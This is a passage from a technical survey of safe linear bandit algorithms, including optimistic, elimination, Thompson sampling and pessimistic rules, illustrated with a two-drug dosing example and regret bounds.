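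Hutchinson and colleagues compared the two rules on random problems in two dimensions, with ten random directions and noise of standard deviation 0.1. They ran 30 trials of 50,000 rounds with a limit b between 0.25 and 1, and 30 trials of 100,000 rounds with b between 0.05 and 0.25. ROFUL had lower average regret with the larger limits. With the smaller limits, the two rules had similar average regret, but GenOP's results varied less from trial to trial.

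They read this as support for the comparison of the bounds, and the results do point in the same direction. But the learner was given √2 as the upper bound on the lengths of both θ and a, and with equal bounds the condition above reduces to ‖θ‖ < b. Given how they drew θ and b, this holds in only about a third of problems with large limits and about 2 per cent of those with small ones. ROFUL therefore did better than its bound suggests in both settings. A likely reason is the size of κ, which by the formula is between 3.8 and 12.3 for the larger limits and as high as 58 for the smallest.

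GenOP has a computational advantage over ROFUL because it searches the certified set, which is convex whenever X is. ROFUL searches the plausibly safe set, which is generally not convex even when X is. This advantage hardly matters when there are only a few directions, because the learner can check the largest plausible dose in each one.

### When one direction is clearly best

The log²T bound for a known polytope does not carry over to an unknown limit, because certified doses can come arbitrarily close to x*. Hutchinson and colleagues recover part of the result by defining the gap Δ as the smallest difference in reward between x* and any safe action in another direction. In the two-drug example, the best safe dose of drug one gives a reward of 0.6 and x* gives 0.75, so Δ = 0.15.

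Let v_t be the largest truly safe action in the direction that ROFUL chooses. If the direction is right, v_t is x*. Otherwise v_t earns at least Δ less than x*. An argument like the one above shows that θᵀ(x* − v_t) is at most 4Sw_t(x_t)/b, where S is the larger of S_θ and S_a. Each wrong choice therefore requires a width of at least bΔ/(4S), and the elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen:

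number of wrong directions ≤ (32S²β_T²d/(b²Δ²))·log(1 + T/(λd)).

The bound on the number of times ROFUL chooses a wrong direction is of order d² log²T/(b²Δ²). A learner that knows Δ can use this bound as a stopping rule, playing ROFUL until it has chosen one direction more times than the bound. That direction must be the right one, so the learner restarts with a one-dimensional problem in which it only has to find the dose. The total regret is of order d²/(b²Δ) + √T/b, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of drugs no longer affects the term that grows like √T. The √T term remains because the learner still has to approach an unknown limit. GenOP has a similar guarantee.

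The result is mostly of theoretical interest. Even with β held at 1 and λ = 1, the bound for the two-drug example allows 97,000 wrong choices in 10,000 rounds and 149,000 in a million, whereas ROFUL made none in the noise-free calculation. The gap Δ is also zero if the physician can mix drugs freely, because a slightly different mixture points in a slightly different direction and earns almost the same.

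### A short list of directions

For a finite list of directions, a different algorithm has a better bound when there are many drugs. Suppose the physician can choose among k fixed mixtures and vary only the dose. The action set then consists of k line segments starting at zero, which Hutchinson and colleagues call a *finite star-convex set*. Their algorithm Safe-PE, for "safe phased elimination", works in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds. In each phase the learner

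1. repeatedly plays the least certain of the largest certified doses in the remaining directions;
2. discards the directions whose estimated reward is too low;
3. recalculates the largest certified dose in each remaining direction.

In step 2, a direction may look poor only because its certified dose is still small, so the learner adds an allowance of 2S/b times the width before deciding whether to discard it. Without this allowance, the learner could discard the direction of x*.

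Safe-PE benefits from choosing each phase's actions before seeing that phase's readings. If the noise is also independent between rounds, the learner can use ordinary confidence intervals instead of the ellipsoid, which must hold for actions that depend on past noise. It needs one interval per direction, because scaling the interval for one dose gives the interval for every other dose in that direction.

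With 100 drugs given one at a time, 10,000 patients, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise term in the radius is about 4.8R for Safe-PE and 36R for the ellipsoid. Safe-PE's radius depends on the number of directions only through a logarithm, and its regret is of order √(dT)/b², up to logarithmic factors. With 2^d directions, that logarithm adds a factor of √d to the regret, which removes the advantage over the ellipsoid.

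Safe-PE's bound has b² in the denominator where ROFUL's has b, so it can be the larger of the two when b is small. Its smaller dependence on d may also not help in practice. Hutchinson and colleagues tested both algorithms on a problem with ten coordinate directions and b = 0.5, and ROFUL had clearly lower regret. They ran only three trials of this one problem, but they note that elimination algorithms often perform worse than optimistic ones in ordinary linear bandits too. Safe-PE also restarts its estimates in every phase, which discards most of its data.

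### Limits that are not linear

Both methods extend to safety constraints of almost any shape. *Optimistic Algorithms for Safe Linear Bandits Under General Constraints* (Hutchinson, Zibaie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward linear but lets each action x produce several responses, Ax plus noise, where A is an unknown matrix and the responses must lie in a known set G. The earlier work on sharp corners had a similar constraint and achieved regret of order T^(2/3) after a phase of random exploration. The 2025 algorithms achieve regret of order d√T without that phase.

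They need G to be a union of convex pieces, each containing a box of half-width r around zero. An L-shape qualifies if zero lies inside the corner where its two arms overlap. The spike whose sides meet at an angle of zero does not qualify, because no convex piece can contain both its tip and a box around zero.

The condition guarantees that scaling an action down always creates room for error. Take a plausibly safe action x with width w, and let u be a plausible response to x that lies in G. Some convex piece contains both u and the box around zero. If the learner moves from u towards zero until it reaches αu, convexity ensures that the piece also contains a box of half-width (1 − α)r around αu. All plausible responses to αx are within 2αw of αu, so αx is certified when

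2αw ≤ (1 − α)r, which holds for α = r/(r + 2w).

This is the earlier scaling factor with r in place of b, and the rest of both proofs goes through almost unchanged.

The 2025 version of GenOP, called OptPess, also separates the two sources of uncertainty. When actions have length at most 1, its bonus is the width for the reward plus 2S_θ/r times the width for the constraint. A physician with precise toxicity readings and noisy benefit readings therefore needs a smaller bonus than a single common κ would give.

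The extension also covers a limit on actual rather than expected toxicity. The learner shrinks G by a fixed margin that depends on the noise, so that each patient's reading stays within the limit with a chosen probability. This addresses part of Dragazis and Pacchiano's objection, but in their model the noise grows with the dose, so a fixed margin is not enough.

Neither algorithm is easy to compute for a general G. When X and G are convex, Hutchinson and colleagues replace the OptPess problem with 2d convex problems per round. For ROFUL, they handle finite unions of cones or of norm balls (sets such as cubes and ellipsoids centred at zero) by solving 4d² convex problems for each piece. A single linear limit counts as one cone, so 30 drugs require 60 problems for OptPess and 3,600 for ROFUL. With these replacements, the regret bound for both algorithms rises to order d^(3/2)√T, and for OptPess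 it also grows with the number of responses.

As a proof of concept, Hutchinson and colleagues ran ten trials of ROFUL on a simulated electricity network with 22 nodes. A supplier sets the next day's prices without knowing how customers will react, and the resulting demand must keep voltages and power flows within their limits. The true limits are not convex, so the simulation used a convex set of demands inside them. The simulation included no competing algorithm, so the results give little evidence of how much ROFUL gains over the alternatives.

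### Rewards that change from round to round

In *online convex optimisation*, the learner chooses an action each round and incurs a loss given by a convex function that may change from round to round. The losses need not come from one fixed θ plus noise, so the learner cannot rely on estimating θ more and more accurately. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2025) adds an unknown linear constraint to this problem. Its algorithm, OSOCO ("optimistically safe online convex optimisation"), has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and never violates the constraint.

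For a fixed constraint, the best earlier regret bound under the same assumptions was of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the improvement to √T lowers the bound over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000. OSOCO has the same guarantees when the constraint varies randomly over time. Earlier work on that problem also reached √T regret, but it allowed total violations of order √T. The comparison is not entirely direct, because the earlier results covered more general convex constraints and used different assumptions.

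## Posterior sampling inside the safe set

Posterior sampling replaces the joint choice of action and parameter with one random draw. The learner draws a reward parameter θ̃_t from a distribution centred on its estimate, then plays the action that would be best if θ̃_t were true. (Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, hence the other name, Thompson sampling.) With a known action set, each round has three steps:

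1. draw a vector η_t of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and set θ̃_t = θ̂_t + s_tV_t^(−1/2)η_t, where s_t controls the spread;
2. play the action x_t that maximises θ̃_tᵀx;
3. observe the benefit and update θ̂_t and V_t.

The learner fixes θ̃_t before choosing an action, so the objective in step 2 is linear and lacks the bonus that makes the optimistic problem hard to solve. If the doses of 30 drugs can each vary independently between zero and a maximum, the learner gives the maximum dose of every drug whose drawn weight is positive and none of the others. This takes 30 comparisons, while the optimistic rule may have to check over a billion corners of the set of allowed doses.

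The randomness also replaces the need for a separate source of exploration. The drawn benefit of an action x has standard deviation s_t√(xᵀV_t⁻¹x), which is proportional to the action's width. The drawn benefit therefore varies little for a familiar treatment but widely for a neglected one, so a neglected treatment occasionally has the highest draw and the learner tries it.

### An average-case guarantee

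If θ comes from a known prior distribution and the learner also knows the distribution of the noise, it can draw θ̃_t from the exact posterior, the distribution of θ given the data so far. According to *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020), Russo and Van Roy (2014) obtained the first general guarantee for this case by linking sampling to optimism.

Given the data, θ and θ̃_t have the same distribution. The best action x* depends on θ in exactly the way that x_t depends on θ̃_t, so x* and x_t have the same distribution too. Now let U_t(x) = θ̂_tᵀx + w_t(x) be the optimistic score. It depends only on past data, so U_t(x*) and U_t(x_t) have the same average, and the expected loss in round t is

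E[θᵀx* − θᵀx_t] = E[θᵀx* − U_t(x*)] + E[U_t(x_t) − θᵀx_t].

As long as the ellipsoid contains θ, the first bracket on the right is at most zero and the second is at most 2w_t(x_t). Summing over rounds gives d√T log T, the same rate as for the optimistic rule. The learner never computes U_t, which appears only in the proof. Any other valid upper bound would work in its place, so a sampling learner benefits from the tightest bound anyone can prove, even one too hard to compute.

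When the limit is unknown, a learner that samples θ̃_t and maximises over the certified set plays an action with the same distribution as the best *certified* action. The argument therefore bounds only the loss relative to that action, not the regret of safety.

### Why worst-case guarantees need a wider draw

The Bayesian result bounds regret averaged over values of θ. A physician faces one fixed θ and has no reason to trust a particular prior, so the regret bounds elsewhere in the theory hold for every θ. Such a bound is harder to prove for posterior sampling.

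The proof for the optimistic rule uses the inequality θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θᵀx* in every round. We call a draw *optimistic* when it satisfies this inequality. Since x_t is the best action for θ̃_t, a draw is optimistic whenever θ̃_tᵀx* ≥ θᵀx*. The estimated reward of x* may be too low by up to w_t(x*) = β_t√(x*ᵀV_t⁻¹x*), and the draw adds s_t√(x*ᵀV_t⁻¹x*) times a standard Gaussian variable Z. The draw is therefore guaranteed to be optimistic only when Z ≥ β_t/s_t.

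With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of standard deviation R, the exact posterior has s_t = R. In the earlier example with five drugs and R = 1, β_t reaches 8.81 after ten thousand patients, and the chance that Z exceeds 8.81 is less than one in 10¹⁸. Agrawal and Goyal (2013), and later Abeille and Lazaric (2017), therefore set s_t = β_t, so that Z only has to exceed 1, which has a 16 per cent chance. With this *variance inflation*, the learner deliberately draws from a distribution whose standard deviation is larger than its actual uncertainty by a factor of order √d.

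An optimistic draw in 16 per cent of rounds is enough. Take any round, and let θ′ be an optimistic parameter that the learner might have drawn, with best action x′. Then θᵀx* ≤ θ′ᵀx′. The learner could also have played x′, so θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θ̃_tᵀx′. Subtracting gives

θᵀx* − θ̃_tᵀx_t ≤ (θ′ − θ̃_t)ᵀx′,

which is at most a constant multiple of the width of x′. Averaged over the optimistic draws, that width is at most 1/p times the average width of the action the learner plays, where p is the chance of an optimistic draw. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the total again, with an extra factor of 1/p, or about six.

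The inflation raises the regret bound to d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors. A d-dimensional standard Gaussian vector has length close to √d, so θ̃_t typically lies √d times as far from the estimate as the edge of the ellipsoid does. The learner can therefore overestimate an action's reward by √d times as much as under the optimistic rule.

The bound in *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) contains the factor 1/√Φ(−ρ/ι), where ρ is the radius of the ellipsoid and ι is the inflation, both in units of the posterior's spread. Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −z. The factor is 2.5 when ι = ρ and about 1,900 when ρ is five times ι. Since ρ grows like √d, a learner that does not inflate the posterior gets a bound that is exponential in d.

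### Safe-LTS

Moradipari and colleagues extended this to an unknown safety limit with Safe-LTS. The learner draws θ̃_t as above, but maximises θ̃_tᵀx over the certified set. Only the reward parameter is sampled. The safety test still uses the whole ellipsoid for a, so an unlucky draw can reduce the patient's benefit but cannot cause an overdose.

As before, x* may not be certified, but the scaled-down action αx* with α = b/(b + 2w_t(x*)) is, so θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ αθ̃_tᵀx*. The draw is therefore optimistic whenever

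θ̃_tᵀx* ≥ θᵀx*·(1 + 2w_t(x*)/b).

With η_t scaled by β_t, the left side equals θ̂_tᵀx* + w_t(x*)·uᵀη_t for some vector u of length one, and θ̂_tᵀx* is at least θᵀx* − w_t(x*). Since θᵀx* is at most LS, it is enough that

w_t(x*)·uᵀη_t ≥ w_t(x*) + 2LS·w_t(x*)/b.

The width cancels, which leaves uᵀη_t ≥ 1 + 2LS/b. Moradipari and colleagues require the distribution of η_t to meet this *anti-concentration* condition with some fixed probability p in every direction u. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 + 2LS/b in each coordinate meets it with p = 0.16. With L = 1, the threshold equals the κ that GenOP uses for its larger bonus, and it serves the same purpose.

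The regret is again of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, so the unknown limit changes the constant but not the rate. GenOP's computable relaxation matches this rate but solves 2d cone programs per round, while Safe-LTS solves one. The best argument for sampling is that it has the same worst-case rate as the other rules a learner can run on a large continuous action set, with much less computation.

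### The two drugs again

In the two-drug example, the plain optimistic rule gives drug one forever. If the learner instead samples with β = 1 and no further inflation, the drawn benefit of a full dose has standard deviation 0.1 for drug one and 0.5 for drug two. At the largest certified doses, the drawn benefit has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.083 for drug one, and mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.25 for drug two. Drug two therefore has the higher drawn benefit, and is chosen, in about 17 per cent of rounds.

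Suppose the learner had already given drug one often enough to certify the full dose and know the drug's benefit exactly. It would still choose drug two whenever drug two's drawn benefit per full dose exceeded 1.2, which happens in 8 per cent of rounds. The learner cannot settle on drug one permanently, because its uncertainty about drug two does not shrink until it gives drug two.

Each dose of drug two then raises the certified dose and the estimated benefit. If β stays at 1 and further readings are noise-free, the expected total loss over 10,000 patients is about 20, compared with 60 for GenOP and 5 for ROFUL.

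Moradipari and colleagues' theorem requires a wider draw. With b = 0.5 and L = S = 1, the threshold is 5, so the standard deviations become 0.5 and 2.5. The learner now chooses drug two in about 42 per cent of rounds. In another 5 per cent, both drawn benefits are negative, so the learner gives the patient neither drug, loses 0.75 and learns nothing.

### Simulations against optimistic rules

Moradipari and colleagues ran Safe-LTS for 10,000 rounds on random problems with four-dimensional actions. Its regret over 20 problems was of the same order as that of a sampling learner given the safe set. It always beat the plain optimistic rule, and its results varied much less from problem to problem.

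It is less clear whether sampling beats an enlarged bonus. On one chosen problem with b = 0.0615, the optimistic rule with a bonus enlarged by 1 + 2LS/b had almost linear regret, while Safe-LTS did well. On randomly generated problems, the enlarged bonus did better. Moradipari and colleagues had no regret proof for that rule, but the later proof for GenOP rules out linear regret in the long run, provided the learner enlarges only the reward ellipsoid and not the one in the safety test. On the chosen problem the factor exceeds 20 even for a learner that knows the length of θ, so 10,000 rounds may be too few for such a large bonus to shrink enough. The optimistic rules in these tests also used the polytope relaxation, which can double the bonus in four dimensions. The results support sampling over the plain optimistic rule, but they are little evidence of how sampling compares with a well-tuned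 bonus.

A further test suggests that the theorem's inflation is larger than necessary later in a run. Moradipari and colleagues lowered the threshold linearly from 1 + 2LS/b to zero over the T rounds, reasoning that the draw has less to compensate for as the certified set approaches the true safe set. This reduced the regret, but they did not prove a regret bound for the decreasing threshold.

### Falling back on a baseline

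Sampling also works when the limit is a floor under the reward. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, the learner knows a baseline action x_b with expected reward r_b, such as an established treatment, and every action must earn at least (1 − α)r_b. The algorithm SCLTS draws θ̃_t and maximises over the actions that meet this floor under every plausible θ. That set can be empty early on, so the learner needs something else to play. It mixes the baseline with a little random exploration:

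x_t = (1 − ρ)x_b + ρζ_t, where ζ_t is random and ρ is small enough to keep the mixture above the floor.

The learner plays the sampled action only once the smallest eigenvalue of V_t has reached (2Lβ_t/(g + αr_b))², where g is a known lower bound on how much better x* is than the baseline. Every confidence width is then at most half of g + αr_b. Since x* satisfies the safety constraint with slack of at least g + αr_b, it is certified as safe. The regret of safety is then zero, and the usual analysis of posterior sampling applies.

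The number of baseline rounds grows like log T, compared with a bound of order √T for Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, but the constant can be very large. In two dimensions with L = S = 1, β held at 1, r_b = 0.6, g = 0.15 and α = 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue must reach 91. If ζ_t is uniform on the unit circle, the largest ρ guaranteed to be safe is αr_b/(r_b + S) = 0.0375, and each round adds ρ²/2, or about 0.0007, to the smallest eigenvalue. The learner would therefore play the mixture almost 130,000 times before its first sampled action.

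### Sampling the limit as well

Safe-LTS still has to solve a cone program in every round, because its safety test contains a width. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, remove the width from the optimisation by drawing the risk parameter too. Their method, COLTS, uses one random vector ζ_t for both:

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_tV_t^(−1/2)ζ_t and ã_t = â_t − β_tV_t^(−1/2)ζ_t.

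The learner then maximises θ̃_tᵀx subject to ãₜᵀx ≤ b. If X is a polytope, this is an ordinary linear program.

The opposite signs are the main idea. Whenever the component of ζ_t along V_t^(−1/2)x* is at least 1, the draw both values x* at no less than its true benefit and makes it look safe. With several limits, every risk parameter gets the same shift, so the chance of this event does not depend on how many limits there are. If the draws were independent, each limit would get its own opportunity to exclude x*. With standard Gaussian draws and nine limits, the chance of passing all ten conditions could be as low as 0.16 to the power ten, about one in a hundred million. (Gangrade and Saligrama note that useful draws become rare more slowly than this in practice.)

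In the two-drug example, a draw that makes drug two look more beneficial also makes it look less toxic. With the same standard Gaussian noise, COLTS picks drug two in about 44 per cent of rounds instead of 17.

An action that looks safe under ã_t may be unsafe in reality, and Gangrade and Saligrama offer three versions with different ways of handling this:

- S-COLTS needs a known safe action with some slack. It scales the sampled action back towards the safe one until the result is certified, much as ROFUL does. With high probability it never breaks the limit, and its regret is of order (1 + Δ/Γ)·d^(3/2)√T, where Γ is the slack at the safe action and Δ is how much less than x* that action earns.
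- E-COLTS plays the sampled action as it is and adds some forced exploration. It needs no known safe action, only the existence of one with slack. Violations can occur, but their sum is of order d^(3/2)√T. The regret has the same rate, plus a term that grows like 1/Γ⁴.
- R-COLTS makes several draws per round, a number that grows like log t, and acts on the one that promises the highest reward. Regret and total violation are both of order d^(3/2)√T, even if no action has any slack.

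R-COLTS uses the best of several draws, which makes it close to an optimistic rule. If a single draw is optimistic with probability 0.28, the best of 20 is optimistic with probability above 0.998, and the proof for the optimistic rule applies almost unchanged.

Gangrade and Saligrama timed S-COLTS against Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine limits. On a laptop, a hundred runs of 50,000 rounds took 18.70 minutes with S-COLTS and 96.66 minutes with Safe-LTS, about 5.2 times as long. S-COLTS also had slightly lower median regret, and neither algorithm broke a limit in any run. They left out the optimistic rules, which they expected to be about 18 times slower than Safe-LTS. The speed-up depends on the solvers and the problem, but a linear program should generally be quicker to solve than a cone program of the same size.

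The theorem uses noise vectors of length √(3d), about 5.2 here, but the experiment used vectors of length 0.5, so its regret is not evidence for the theorem. A vector of length 0.5 cannot have a component of 1 in any direction, so the event on which the proof relies cannot occur. Even so, in a pilot test, the best reward in the sampled problem was at least as high as the true best reward in nearly every round.

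### Is the extra √d real?

Small noise often works, but Hamidi and Bayati constructed problems in which a learner that does not inflate its draws loses a constant amount per round for a number of rounds exponential in d. Their result shows that the √d in the regret bound is more than an artifact of the proof.

One example has only three actions, in 3d dimensions. The learner assumes that the weights are independent with mean zero and variance one, but their true mean is μ > 0. A′ puts −1/√d on each of the first d coordinates. A does the same and also puts 1/√d on each of the remaining 2d. The third action is the zero vector. The expected reward is around μ√d for A, around −μ√d for A′ and exactly zero for the third action.

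With probability 1/4 the learner starts with A′ and gets a reward near −μ√d. It then raises its estimated weights on the first d coordinates from zero to about μ/2. Both A′ and A have negative entries there, so it predicts a reward of about −μ√d/2 for each. The sampled value of A has a standard deviation of only 1.6, so it rarely exceeds zero, and the learner almost always plays the zero action. That action gives no information about the weights, so the learner faces the same choice in the next round.

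In Hamidi and Bayati's construction with μ = 1 and d = 100, the learner has about a 0.08 per cent chance of choosing A, the best action, in each round, so it waits some 1,300 rounds on average before trying it. For d = 400, the average wait is about eight billion rounds. Inflating the standard deviation by √300 for d = 100 raises the chance to almost 40 per cent. The learner also fails in another of their examples, where the action sets change over time, because the readings are *less* noisy than it assumes. The optimistic rule has neither problem, since its ellipsoid does not depend on a prior.

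Inflation prevents this failure but can itself add to the regret. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe inflation as *tempering*: the learner raises the likelihood of its data to a power α below 1, as though it had seen only a fraction α of the data. Setting α proportional to 1/d multiplies the variance by about d. With this choice, they prove the usual upper bound on regret of order d^(3/2)√T log T and state a lower bound of order d^(3/2)√T. So a sampler that inflates this much does incur the extra factor of √d in regret on some problems, and a better proof cannot remove it.

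These results apply to algorithms that use a single draw from a posterior with a fixed inflation. They do not show that every randomised algorithm must lose a factor of √d. Jaiswal and colleagues cite one that switches between sampling and optimism and achieves the optimal worst-case rate. The penalty is also smaller when there are few actions, because the draw has to be accurate only for those actions. In the bound from *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications*, a factor that grows like √d becomes one of order √log(nT) when there are n actions.

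Hamidi and Bayati also give conditions under which a constant inflation is enough. The best action must vary from round to round without favoring any direction, and the learner's uncertainty must not be concentrated in a few directions. In simulations with 50 dimensions and 100 new random actions per round, a version that usually inflated by 5 performed almost as well as one without inflation, and much better than the fully inflated one. This is encouraging for a website that shows different products to every visitor, but it does not help the physician in the dosing problem, where x* is the same for every patient.

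## Pessimism about reward as well as safety

Optimism and posterior sampling both lead the learner towards treatments it knows little about. A physician might prefer the reverse: if uncertain toxicity counts against a dose, uncertain benefit could count against it too. The *pessimistic rule* plays the certified action that maximises

θ̂_tᵀx − w_t(x),

which is the lowest benefit of x under any plausible θ. Bandit papers call it the lower-confidence-bound rule, or LCB. The *greedy rule* ignores the width and maximises θ̂_tᵀx. Both are GenOP's formula with a different κ, −1 for the pessimistic rule and 0 for the greedy one. Since both choose from the certified set, they are as safe as the optimistic rule.

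In the two-drug example, the largest certified doses are 0.833 of drug one and 0.5 of drug two, and they score as follows.

| Rule | Drug one | Drug two |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (κ = 1) | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| Greedy (κ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pessimistic (κ = −1) | 0.417 | 0 |

All three rules choose drug one, but by very different margins. Even the greedy rule penalises an unfamiliar drug, because uncertainty lowers its certified dose. The pessimistic rule also assigns a lower value to each unit of that dose.

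### The case for caution

A pessimistic score is a lower bound on an action's expected reward. As long as the ellipsoid contains θ, the physician knows that 0.833 of drug one has an expected benefit of at least 0.417.

Greedy choice has no such protection against lucky readings. Suppose one treatment has a true benefit of 1 and 100 earlier readings, while 99 others have no benefit and one reading each, all with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 99 readings is about 2.5 on average, so the greedy rule almost always picks a worthless treatment. The pessimistic rule subtracts a width of 3/√n from the average of n readings, so it scores the good treatment at about 0.7, and any of the worthless ones scores higher only about 1 per cent of the time. Jin, Yang and Wang call this problem a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). The same data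 produce both the errors and the choice, so the greedy rule tends to choose an action whose value is greatly overestimated.

The pessimistic action is also easier to compute than the optimistic one. Subtracting the width makes the objective concave, so when X is convex, standard software can find the best certified action. The greedy objective is simpler still, because it is linear.

### Why a low score never rises

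Pessimism about reward causes trouble when the learner has to collect its own data. Suppose, as before, that the true benefits of drugs one and two are 0.6 and 0.75, and that a full dose of drug two is the best safe action. The pessimistic learner gives drug one, whose score rises from 0.417 towards 0.6 as readings come in. Drug two gets no readings, so its score stays at zero and the learner loses at least 0.15 per patient.

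The plain optimistic rule also gets stuck in this example, but only because of the safety test, whereas pessimism fails even without one. Suppose the physician knows that full doses of both drugs are safe and that drug one has a benefit of exactly 0.6. Drug two cures three patients in four. A cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the drug's expected benefit is 0.75. The physician has four earlier readings of drug two and estimates its benefit by their average, with a width of 1/√n after n readings.

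Even if drug two cured all four patients, its lower value would be only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The physician therefore gives drug one, learns nothing about drug two and faces the same comparison with the next patient. The regret is exactly 0.15T, or 1,500 after 10,000 patients.

The greedy rule does better here, but its expected regret still grows linearly with T. It rejects drug two forever if the drug cured at most two of the four patients, which happens with probability 26 per cent, so its expected regret is at least 0.039T.

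*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) uses a similar construction to prove a general lower bound on the pessimistic rule's worst-case regret. If the least-tried action has m earlier readings, that regret over T rounds is at least the smaller of 0.07T and 0.15T/√m. Old data help, but even with 10,000 readings of every action, the worst-case loss averages at least 0.0015 per round, however large T is.

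Learners can fail in these ways without being unusually timid. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. Each product starts with N reviews. If the products differ in quality by less than about 1/√N, the probability that greedy customers all buy the worse one is at least of order 1/√N. The same holds for any degree of pessimism, even if it varies from customer to customer.

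A bonus that is too small can also fail. Banihashem and colleagues show that optimism of a fixed strength still leaves a constant chance of permanent failure, which is why the squared radius in standard optimistic rules grows like log T. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) proves a similar result for a linear bandit on a polytope: with too small a radius, the learner has a positive probability of playing only e₁ and −e₁. However, in the model of Banihashem and colleagues, a small share of sufficiently optimistic customers is enough to keep regret low, because everyone reads their reviews.

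### One decision from old records

Pessimism makes much more sense when the physician must write a single treatment guideline from old records and will collect no more data. Exploration is then worthless because nobody will use the results.

Let x̂ be the pessimistic choice, and suppose that x* is certified. Then

θᵀx* − θᵀx̂ ≤ θᵀx* − (θ̂ᵀx̂ − w(x̂))
≤ θᵀx* − (θ̂ᵀx* − w(x*))
≤ 2w(x*).

The first line holds because the true benefit of x̂ is at least its lower value, the second because x̂ has the highest lower value, and the third because the estimate for x* is at most one width below its true benefit. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this argument in a footnote of *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe it was already folklore.

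The optimistic choice x̃ loses at most 2w(x̃) instead. This bound is better online, because playing x̃ reduces its width w(x̃). With a fixed data set, w(x̃) may be large, and no new data will reduce it. The pessimistic bound depends only on how well the data cover the best action.

An unknown limit changes only the constant. If x* is not certified, the scaled-down action αx* with α = b/(b + 2w(x*)) still is. Comparing x̂ with αx* in the same way shows that the pessimistic choice loses at most

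2w(x*)·(1 + θᵀx*/b).

Suppose the two drugs have the same estimated benefits as before, 0.6 and 0.5, with widths of 0.1 and 0.5, but the physician knows that both full doses are safe. The pessimistic guideline recommends drug one because its lower bound is higher (0.5 against 0), and the optimistic guideline recommends drug two because its upper bound is higher (1.0 against 0.7). The records are compatible with a true benefit for drug two of either 0.1 or 0.75. If drug one's true benefit is 0.6, every future patient loses 0.5 under the optimistic guideline in the first case and 0.15 under the pessimistic guideline in the second.

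Jin and colleagues extend the pessimistic bound to sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment in which each dose affects the patient's condition at the next visit. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision and subtracts a width at each step. In their linear model this width has the same form as w_t(x), and they say the method "simply flips the sign" of the exploration bonus. The loss is at most twice the total expected width along the best course of treatment. If K recorded courses cover the best one well enough, the loss shrinks like 1/√K, even if the records contain little information about bad courses.

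Xiao and colleagues show that worst-case loss gives little reason to prefer pessimism when choosing from old data. They study k separate actions and score each by its average reading plus α/√n, where n is the number of readings for that action. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, neutral when it is zero and optimistic when it is positive. For every α within the usual confidence radius, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, because in the worst case the records barely cover the best action and no rule can reliably find it.

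None of the three rules is best on every problem. Pessimism does well when the records cover a good action, and optimism does well when they cover all the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule of any kind comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem.

They do find a reason to favour pessimism when there are many actions. Suppose the records cover five of ten treatments very well and the rest hardly at all, and every set of five is equally likely to be the well-covered one. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller loss bound than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − 1/252, or 99.6 per cent. With one well-covered treatment out of two, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 50 per cent. These figures compare upper bounds, but in simulations of actual losses pessimism was also the best rule on a growing share of problems as the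 number of actions increased.

Real records are rarely a random selection. Doctors mostly prescribe what they think works, which should help pessimism further if they are usually right. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that if they are right often enough, the even simpler rule of choosing the most common action in the records can achieve a better rate than pessimism. According to Sentenac and colleagues, this happens when the best action makes up more than half of the records.

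### Old records followed by new patients

Many learners have old records and also expect new patients. Sentenac and colleagues compare optimism and pessimism in this setting, again with separate actions and no safety limit. If the records cover the actions unevenly and the learner will act only a few times, pessimism has better guarantees relative to the policy that produced the records. If new rounds will far outnumber the old records, optimism has better guarantees relative to both that policy and the best action.

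The algorithm uses an exploration budget to decide when to switch between the rules. It sets a benchmark slightly below the lower value of its first pessimistic choice, so that every pessimistic round earns more than the benchmark. The learner makes the optimistic choice whenever its surplus so far, plus what it could still earn by playing pessimistically in all remaining rounds, covers the worst plausible shortfall from exploring. A physician can therefore explore early if they expect thousands of patients, but has little room to explore if they expect ten.

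Sentenac and colleagues prove that this method does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any time. Extending the proof to an unknown safety limit would need a further argument, because the learner must also explore to enlarge the set of actions certified as safe.

### When varied patients supply the exploration

Greedy play can succeed if the patients differ enough. If drug one suits heavier patients and drug two suits lighter ones, a greedy physician gives both drugs and keeps learning about both. Bastani and Bayati (2017) studied this case in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, partly because deliberate exploration may be unethical in clinical trials.

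As before, the greedy rule loses at most w_t(x_t) + w_t(x*) in a round, where x* is now the best action for the current patient. Suppose the patients vary so much that greedy choices explore every direction, and the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is at least ρt for some ρ > 0. Then no width exceeds β_T L/√(ρt), and summing over rounds gives

Reg_T ≤ 4β_T L√(T/ρ).

No bonus is necessary, because all the widths shrink on their own.

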